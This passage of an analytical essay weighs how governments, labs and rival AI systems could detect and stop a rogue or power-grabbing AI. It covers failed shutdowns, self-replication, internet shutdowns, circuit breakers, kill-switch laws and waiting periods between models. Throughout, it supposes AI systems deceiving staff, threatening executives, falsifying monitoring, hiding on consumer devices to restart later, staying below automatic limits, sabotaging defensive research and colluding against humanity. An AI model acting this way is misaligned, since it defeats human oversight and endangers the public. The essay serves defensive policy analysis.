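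The first five steps could fail for four reasons: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI has compromised the developer's systems, or people can't agree quickly enough that control is lost. If each had an independent one-in-five chance, all four would occur together in about one in 600 cases. But a capable AI would try to cause them by deceiving staff, threatening executives and falsifying the monitoring. An estimate based on ordinary accidents would therefore greatly understate the need for the later steps.

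That analysis covers only AIs that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. If every copy makes another every six hours and a shutdown takes three days from detection, one site could become 4,096 in that time. A large model needs powerful chips, so it might run out of places to go well before reaching that number. Even so, ordering operators one by one to shut down would be hopeless after the first day or so.

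The legal obstacles matter most when an AI seems only moderately dangerous. Colgan and colleagues chose such a case because officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the law, though they would still have to deal with generators, unknown locations and foreign data centres. A government might also face such a case early in a power grab, when the AI would be easiest to stop but the danger wouldn't yet seem to justify breaking the law.

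### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

Vermeer's study, cited earlier on nuclear weapons, considers three ways the United States could act alone and at short notice against an AI spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He gives few durations, so most of the times in this table are rough inferences from the steps he describes.

| Option | Time to take effect | Main cost or risk |
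|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions | Probably hours, with an unknown wait between explosions | Wrecked power grids, and nuclear retaliation |
| Block internet routing | Probably fast once network companies comply, but getting control of them could take much longer | Disruption of banks, hospitals and industry |
| Shut down the internet's address book | About a day | The same, probably with less effect on the AI |
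| Physically disconnect the internet | No complete cutoff in any useful time | Widespread disruption, even if it fails |
| Release an AI to fight the rogue AI | Unknown, because the tools are speculative | People might lose control of that one too |

One nuclear explosion produces a very strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Data centres might still survive, because metal walls alone can weaken the pulse tenfold. The launches would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Getting their consent beforehand would remove much of that danger, but it would take time.

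The internet has no single off switch. Large network companies tell one another which routes are available, and if nearly all of the biggest withdrew their routes together, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of those companies are probably outside the United States. Shutting down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would probably require less foreign cooperation, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are American. But other computers keep copies of the entries, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The shutdown would barely affect a capable AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

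Physically cutting the internet's connections would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Disabling just the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the most important cables could disrupt most traffic, which might slow an AI that needed to move large files. But it would also leave the people hunting the AI without the internet.

The AI tools come in two versions. One, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other would find the rogue AI and delete it. This second version might win because it could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to beat it, and then its makers could lose control of it as well. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than the other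 options.

An internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore the networks before removing it, they will face almost the same problem again, with an AI that may have learned from its first attempt. It could even hide parts of itself on consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it when restrictions end. The shutdown might therefore have to last much longer than it took to impose, while people went without deliveries, payments and perhaps electricity. Somani and colleagues add that containment may not work at all if the AI gains a lot of resources before anybody detects it.

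Vermeer told Hall that a global stop would be almost impossible, but that stopping an AI locally is probably trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable". A manageable response may therefore have to come before the AI first establishes itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes when it is capable but still depends on machines that people can identify.

### Seoul in 2024 and London in 2020

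Political systems can respond within hours. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. Soldiers and police moved to close the National Assembly, and a military decree banned its activities. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get in while their staff blocked doorways with furniture. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after his announcement.

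Nobody had to detect or attribute anything, because Yoon announced martial law himself. The constitution already provided a remedy. A majority of all members of the National Assembly can demand an end to martial law, and the president must comply. Lawmakers didn't have to weigh enormous side effects, since the vote would return the country to normal.

The outcome was still close. Many soldiers avoided using force, and helicopters carrying special forces waited for permission to enter restricted airspace. Machines that followed orders without hesitation could have sealed the chamber an hour earlier, and the legal remedy might then have been useless.

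The response to COVID-19 was much slower. Officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and China confirmed on 20 January that the disease spread between people. The World Health Organization's emergency committee met two days later but was divided, and the organisation did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. Britain's government told people to stay at home on 23 March, 53 days after that declaration and 83 days after the first report.

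British ministers could use existing public health law, so legal authority wasn't the main obstacle. The evidence was uncertain for weeks, and the remedy was untested and extremely expensive. Delay also made the problem bigger, since infections that double every three and a half days quadruple in a week.

Other governments moved faster on the same early reports. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. South Korea, which had handled a MERS outbreak badly in 2015, asked companies to develop tests one week after its first case. Uncertainty therefore can't explain all of Britain's delay. Governments with recent experience of a similar outbreak took simple precautions before they knew how bad this one would be.

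| | South Korea's martial law | COVID-19 in Britain | Open coup by people using AI | Rogue AI spreading through networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Clear within minutes | Unclear for weeks | Clear, but perhaps late | Unclear, perhaps falsified |
| Legal authority | A vote binds the president | Existing health law | May exist, if anyone still obeys it | Untested, and different in each country |
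| Remedy | Known and nearly free | Untested and very costly | Known if soldiers will refuse orders | Untested and very costly, or none |
| Opponent | President with hesitant troops | A virus, which can't plan | People whose machines don't hesitate | An AI that adapts to the response |

Responding to a rogue AI would mostly resemble responding to the pandemic, except that the AI can mislead the responders. A coup by people using AI would resemble the events in Seoul once it was in the open, but if machines held the weapons, citizens might have nobody left to persuade. In both cases delay becomes more harmful over time, because an AI that is adding machines or allies will usually be harder to stop a week later.

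Britain's 83-day response would fit inside the three-month takeover window in *AI 2027* with about a week to spare, if the AI did nothing to slow it. Seoul's six-hour response would be fast enough even for the hypothetical weekend lockout. But Seoul could act that fast because the remedy had been in the constitution for decades, and no comparable remedy exists for a rogue AI.

### Deciding before the alarm

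Labs and governments can save time by making the decision in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have rapid shutdown systems. Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit breakers for AI, such as automatic limits on how many decisions a system can make alone. These breakers should cut the connection if they themselves fail. Since companies and regulators already use such devices elsewhere, they could introduce them for AI with fairly little political difficulty.

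Automatic shutdowns suit accidents better than power grabs. A group of trading programs in a harmful loop will stop when somebody breaks the loop, but a hostile AI can learn where the limits are and stay below them. It could also trigger false alarms until people raised the limits. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends that people authorise increasingly severe steps against a hostile AI and keep each in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift. Shutting down power across a country would require very high confidence and the highest political authority. He suggests that an automatic shutdown with an extreme threshold might still help in a crisis where people can no longer carry one out themselves.

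Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data centre chip could need a signal from the authorities each minute to keep working. Officials could then shut the chips down quickly by stopping the signal, without having to find the machines, but they would still have to decide to do it. The signal would also be a tempting target, since anyone who controlled it could switch off their rivals' AI and leave their own running. Giving one official control of it would make a coup easier.

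Governments have begun to prepare, mostly through plans and proposed laws. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. After the Hugging Face attack, US lawmakers began preparing a bill that would let the government order an emergency shutdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress that summer, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It was still in committee in mid-September.

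Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers haven't made clear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off or when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who decides and too little on carrying out the decision. Both criticisms can be right. In the Brown paper's example, a legal duty on the original developer wouldn't help, because it has no control over the adapted AI. A duty on the firm running the machines would help only if that firm knew something was wrong, but its logs would show no problem.

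## Whether rival AI systems can respond at the same speed

Courts, committees and grid operators are slow, but the many-AIs argument doesn't have to rely on them. Rival companies and states will have AI systems too, and those might notice a power grab, identify the culprit and act within minutes. For that to work, four things have to be true at once:

- rivals' AIs are about as fast and capable as the grabber's
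- protecting things is not much harder than attacking them
- the defending AIs are already running where the attack comes, with permission to act
- the defending AIs don't depend on the grabber's AI or take its side

Faster detection alone may not be enough. In the earlier worked example, rivals needed four months to stop a rogue AI's purchases but had only three. If AI does the noticing and tracing a hundred times faster, those steps take less than a day instead of two and a half months, and the rivals stop the purchases in time, after about six weeks. But if the rogue AI also works ten times faster, it finishes buying in nine days. The rivals are then about five weeks too late, because ministers and police take as long as before.

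### Copying the attacker

In some two-player games, an extra move never hurts, so mathematicians can use a strategy-stealing argument to show that the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use the same method, and both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) adapts the idea to AI. Christiano supposes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", such as money or machines that they can later use for whatever they want. If rogue AIs start with 1% of the world's resources and everyone else copies their methods, the AIs should end up with roughly 1% of the influence. Christiano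 said in the comments that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument.

The assumption that rivals can respond at the same speed fits competition for resources better than it fits violence. If a rogue AI builds factories, its rivals can do the same. But if it releases an engineered disease, they need vaccines and clean air rather than a disease of their own, and these defenses may take much longer to produce than the disease did.

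Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that defers to its users will inherit their mistakes. Christiano replied that users wouldn't need to understand the strategy, because they could ask their AI to gather resources and keep the users in control, and it could identify useful resources as well as a hostile AI could. This assumes that someone can build an AI that is as capable as the hostile one and reliably on its users' side. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

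### What a head start is worth

A rival AI can copy an attacker only if it can keep up. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, told 80,000 Hours that this depends on how AI abilities grow. If every AI's ability grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader's ability and a follower's stays the same. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio increases. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever makes it first can quickly find other improvements.

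A simple model shows how late the change could come. Suppose the follower is always three months behind on the same path, and each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before. In this model, the leader's ability becomes infinite on a definite date, though real growth would hit some limit first. When *s* months remain before that date, the leader is 1 + 3/*s* times as capable as the follower. The middle column of the table shows the result if growth instead continues at its initial rate.

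| Time left | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 week | 1.3 times | 14 times |

So a close race can stop being close within a few weeks. Ajeya Cotra makes the same point about today's companies in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But she thinks there is a good chance that once AI is as good as people at AI research, a company a few months ahead will quickly build systems far more powerful than any competitor's.

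In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion with several other researchers, Kokotajlo (2025) said that a six-month gap between the leading AI and the defenders' AI was probably too big. The leading AI could think of an attack that the defenders' AI had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an AI it could trust, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

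Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over would take years. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double its output every year supports this view where a power grab depends on factories, since a six-month head start would then mean only about 1.4 times the production. Kokotajlo's worry applies better to hacking, persuasion and engineered disease, which need little new equipment.

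### Building defences in the same months

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin complains that only one side in the scenario gets AI superpowers. The story itself supports this complaint, since its medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin asks what the rest of the world would do with such technology. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

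For airborne disease, he estimates that better air quality might cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and even a crude boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. He says a 10- to 20-fold cut would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles, but that is true only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out only when each case infects fewer than one other on average. An 18-fold cut brings the measles figure to between 0.7 and 1, but a tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8. An engineered disease could also spread more easily than measles.

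Still, the defenders may not need to stop the disease completely. Buterin thinks a high chance that the attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. For this to work, he says, local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

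He is unusually optimistic about defending against hacking. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs. But if everyone has such tools, developers can find the bugs before they release their software. On persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI to check what a cleverer AI tells them. Everyone would benefit, but politicians, civil servants and some company staff need it most, and they are few enough to equip quickly.

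Several people in the discussion doubted that the defences would exist in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defence really keeps ahead of attack, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions caused by chatbots. abramdemski noted that the defensive technology would come from AI, so if all the best AIs were secretly on the same side, they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version.

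Davidson suggested a test for that kind of sabotage. The developer asks its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence that the AI is holding back, and the developer can train it to stop.

Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous. He said OpenAI isn't doing most of what outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, and the public can't tell whether that shows bad intentions or an ordinary difference of opinion. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff distrust their AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trust it. The test therefore works best for developers who already distrust their AI.

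Buterin says his case gets stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees. Events since July 2025 have pointed to an earlier arrival. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer.

### Installed and authorised

Even a very capable defensive AI can't protect a power station that hasn't installed it, and installing it is partly a legal problem. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI has owners who must obey the law, while a rogue AI can break into servers, steal money and hire people with it. The defender can clean an infected machine if its owner agrees. Otherwise, perhaps only a police AI could step in, and only where the rogue AI was breaking the law. An AI that could take over entirely by legal means would be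 even harder to stop. The defender has some advantages, including public credibility, legitimate money and the cooperation of the authorities.

The main worry in the essay is that an attacker needs to win in only one domain, such as biology or hacking, if that domain is enough for a takeover. Suppose an attacker tries five such domains, and the defence in each has an independent 95% chance of holding. The attacker then has a 23% chance of breaking through somewhere. If each domain instead has three independent layers of defence, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of a breakthrough falls to 0.1% per domain and 0.5% overall. As with independent watchers, this works only if the layers don't share a weakness.

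Early access to a new AI can give the defender time to install defenses. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, the former US Navy secretary says the first mover in software has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". Whoever gets a new bug-finding AI first can repair their own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's. So a lead of a few months can help an attacker as well as a defender.

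Danzig doubts that the US military would use AI quickly. Companies that don't adapt go bankrupt, he says, but nobody sets up a rival navy to replace a slow one. He recalls pressing in the 1990s for troops to be vaccinated against anthrax, while some officers wanted to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat. Officials would be making the same mistake, with less time to correct it, if they put off today's imperfect defences until a superintelligent AI could provide better ones.

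Responding fast also does damage. Several large computer systems failed within days of each other in November 2026, and *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) links some of the failures to the rush to repair flaws that AI tools had found. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Emergency repairs can go wrong because they change core parts of a system. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle because many of their computers are old and were not designed with such threats in mind.

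Patching software can cause disruption even at the National Security Agency, which employs some of the best computer specialists in the world. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports three days of disruption to the agency's classified internal network after staff patched PHP, a common programming language. Some machines didn't come back up. The agency told many staff to come in late, though sources said its intelligence work continued. This is weaker evidence that AI-driven repairs are disruptive than it first appears, because Matishak had earlier reported, in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw.

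Defenders have to choose between installing patches quickly and testing them first. Suppose a rushed patch has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing something important, and two weeks of testing cuts that to one in 10,000. An organisation that installs 60 rushed patches in a month has about a 6% chance of a crash. With 1,200 patches the chance is about 70%, or about 11% if it tests them all first. But testing leaves every flaw open for another two weeks, and an AI that can find the flaws may need only hours to use them. Defenders should accept the crashes if they know a power grab is under way.

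### Relying on one AI for protection from another

Cotra compares defending against AI to policing, where police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to repair flaws as fast as other AIs find them. She expects auditors, police and eventually every army to depend on AI in the same way. If one company, such as Anthropic with its model Claude, got far enough ahead, everyone else might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

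This could also make it easier for people to seize power. If the company had trained its AI to follow the chief executive's orders, she writes, a government that depended on it would in effect be full of foreign double agents. A company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Either way, rivals would lack an AI that was both capable enough to defend them and independent of the company.

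Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody could build up a private lead. Rivals would then have the same AI as the leader, but they would still have to install it and would depend on the company that made it. A second rule would address that dependence by requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop an executive from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to check compliance with both rules. Keeping several companies level would also help, but Cotra notes that a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety work.

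Having AIs from several companies doesn't guarantee that their flaws are independent either, because the companies train them with similar methods and data. Suppose five companies' AIs guard the world's networks and each has a 70% chance of being trustworthy. If those chances are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one AI will raise the alarm and an 84% chance that a majority will be trustworthy. If all five AIs have the same flaw or none does, both figures fall to 70%.

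Untrustworthy AIs might also cooperate deliberately. Cotra worries that the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries could work together to disempower both governments, even if the two AIs had different aims. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Finnveden thought it likely that several misaligned superintelligences would be willing and able to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face are weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would cooperate. Those agents came from one developer and wanted the same thing, so they had little to bargain over.

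AIs might prefer to betray each other. A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of three misaligned AIs could offer to help humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Even if the three AIs' plot was certain to succeed and they would split everything equally, the deal would be better for that AI as long as it had more than a 42% chance of getting its 80%. Thane Ruthenis objected that humans could neither check nor enforce such a deal, so the AI would turn on them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden thought the plot might fall apart, but he doubted that humans would credibly offer so much.

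AIs plotting together would have to trust one another not to report the plot or cheat each other afterwards. Most ways of establishing that trust could also help humans detect the plot. If AIs can prove their intentions to one another by revealing their code, developers may be able to inspect them the same way. If they plan by email, an investigator can pose as an AI and ask to join. This advantage would shrink if AIs became so much more capable than people that they could verify things about each other in ways no human could follow.

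### A waiting period between models

Amodei proposes to slow the process that turns a small lead into a large one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for a law that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could make much longer.

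Suppose an AI could design and train its successor in one month. A company with a three-month lead would be three generations ahead of its rivals. A 60-day wait would lengthen each generation to about three months, reducing that lead to one generation. During the wait, the company could still use the new model to find and repair flaws, and outsiders could test it. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

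Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he admits is generous. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
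|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version. Two extra months would be enough to test many patches, but far too short to replace a country's old computers, let alone its submarines.

The wait also doesn't bind everyone. A rogue AI already running secretly on a company's machines would ignore it. An American law wouldn't cover Chinese companies, which could use the time to catch up. That would make the race closer, as the many-AIs argument requires, but it would also give American companies a reason to resist any longer wait. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes the two countries would probably have to slow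 down together.
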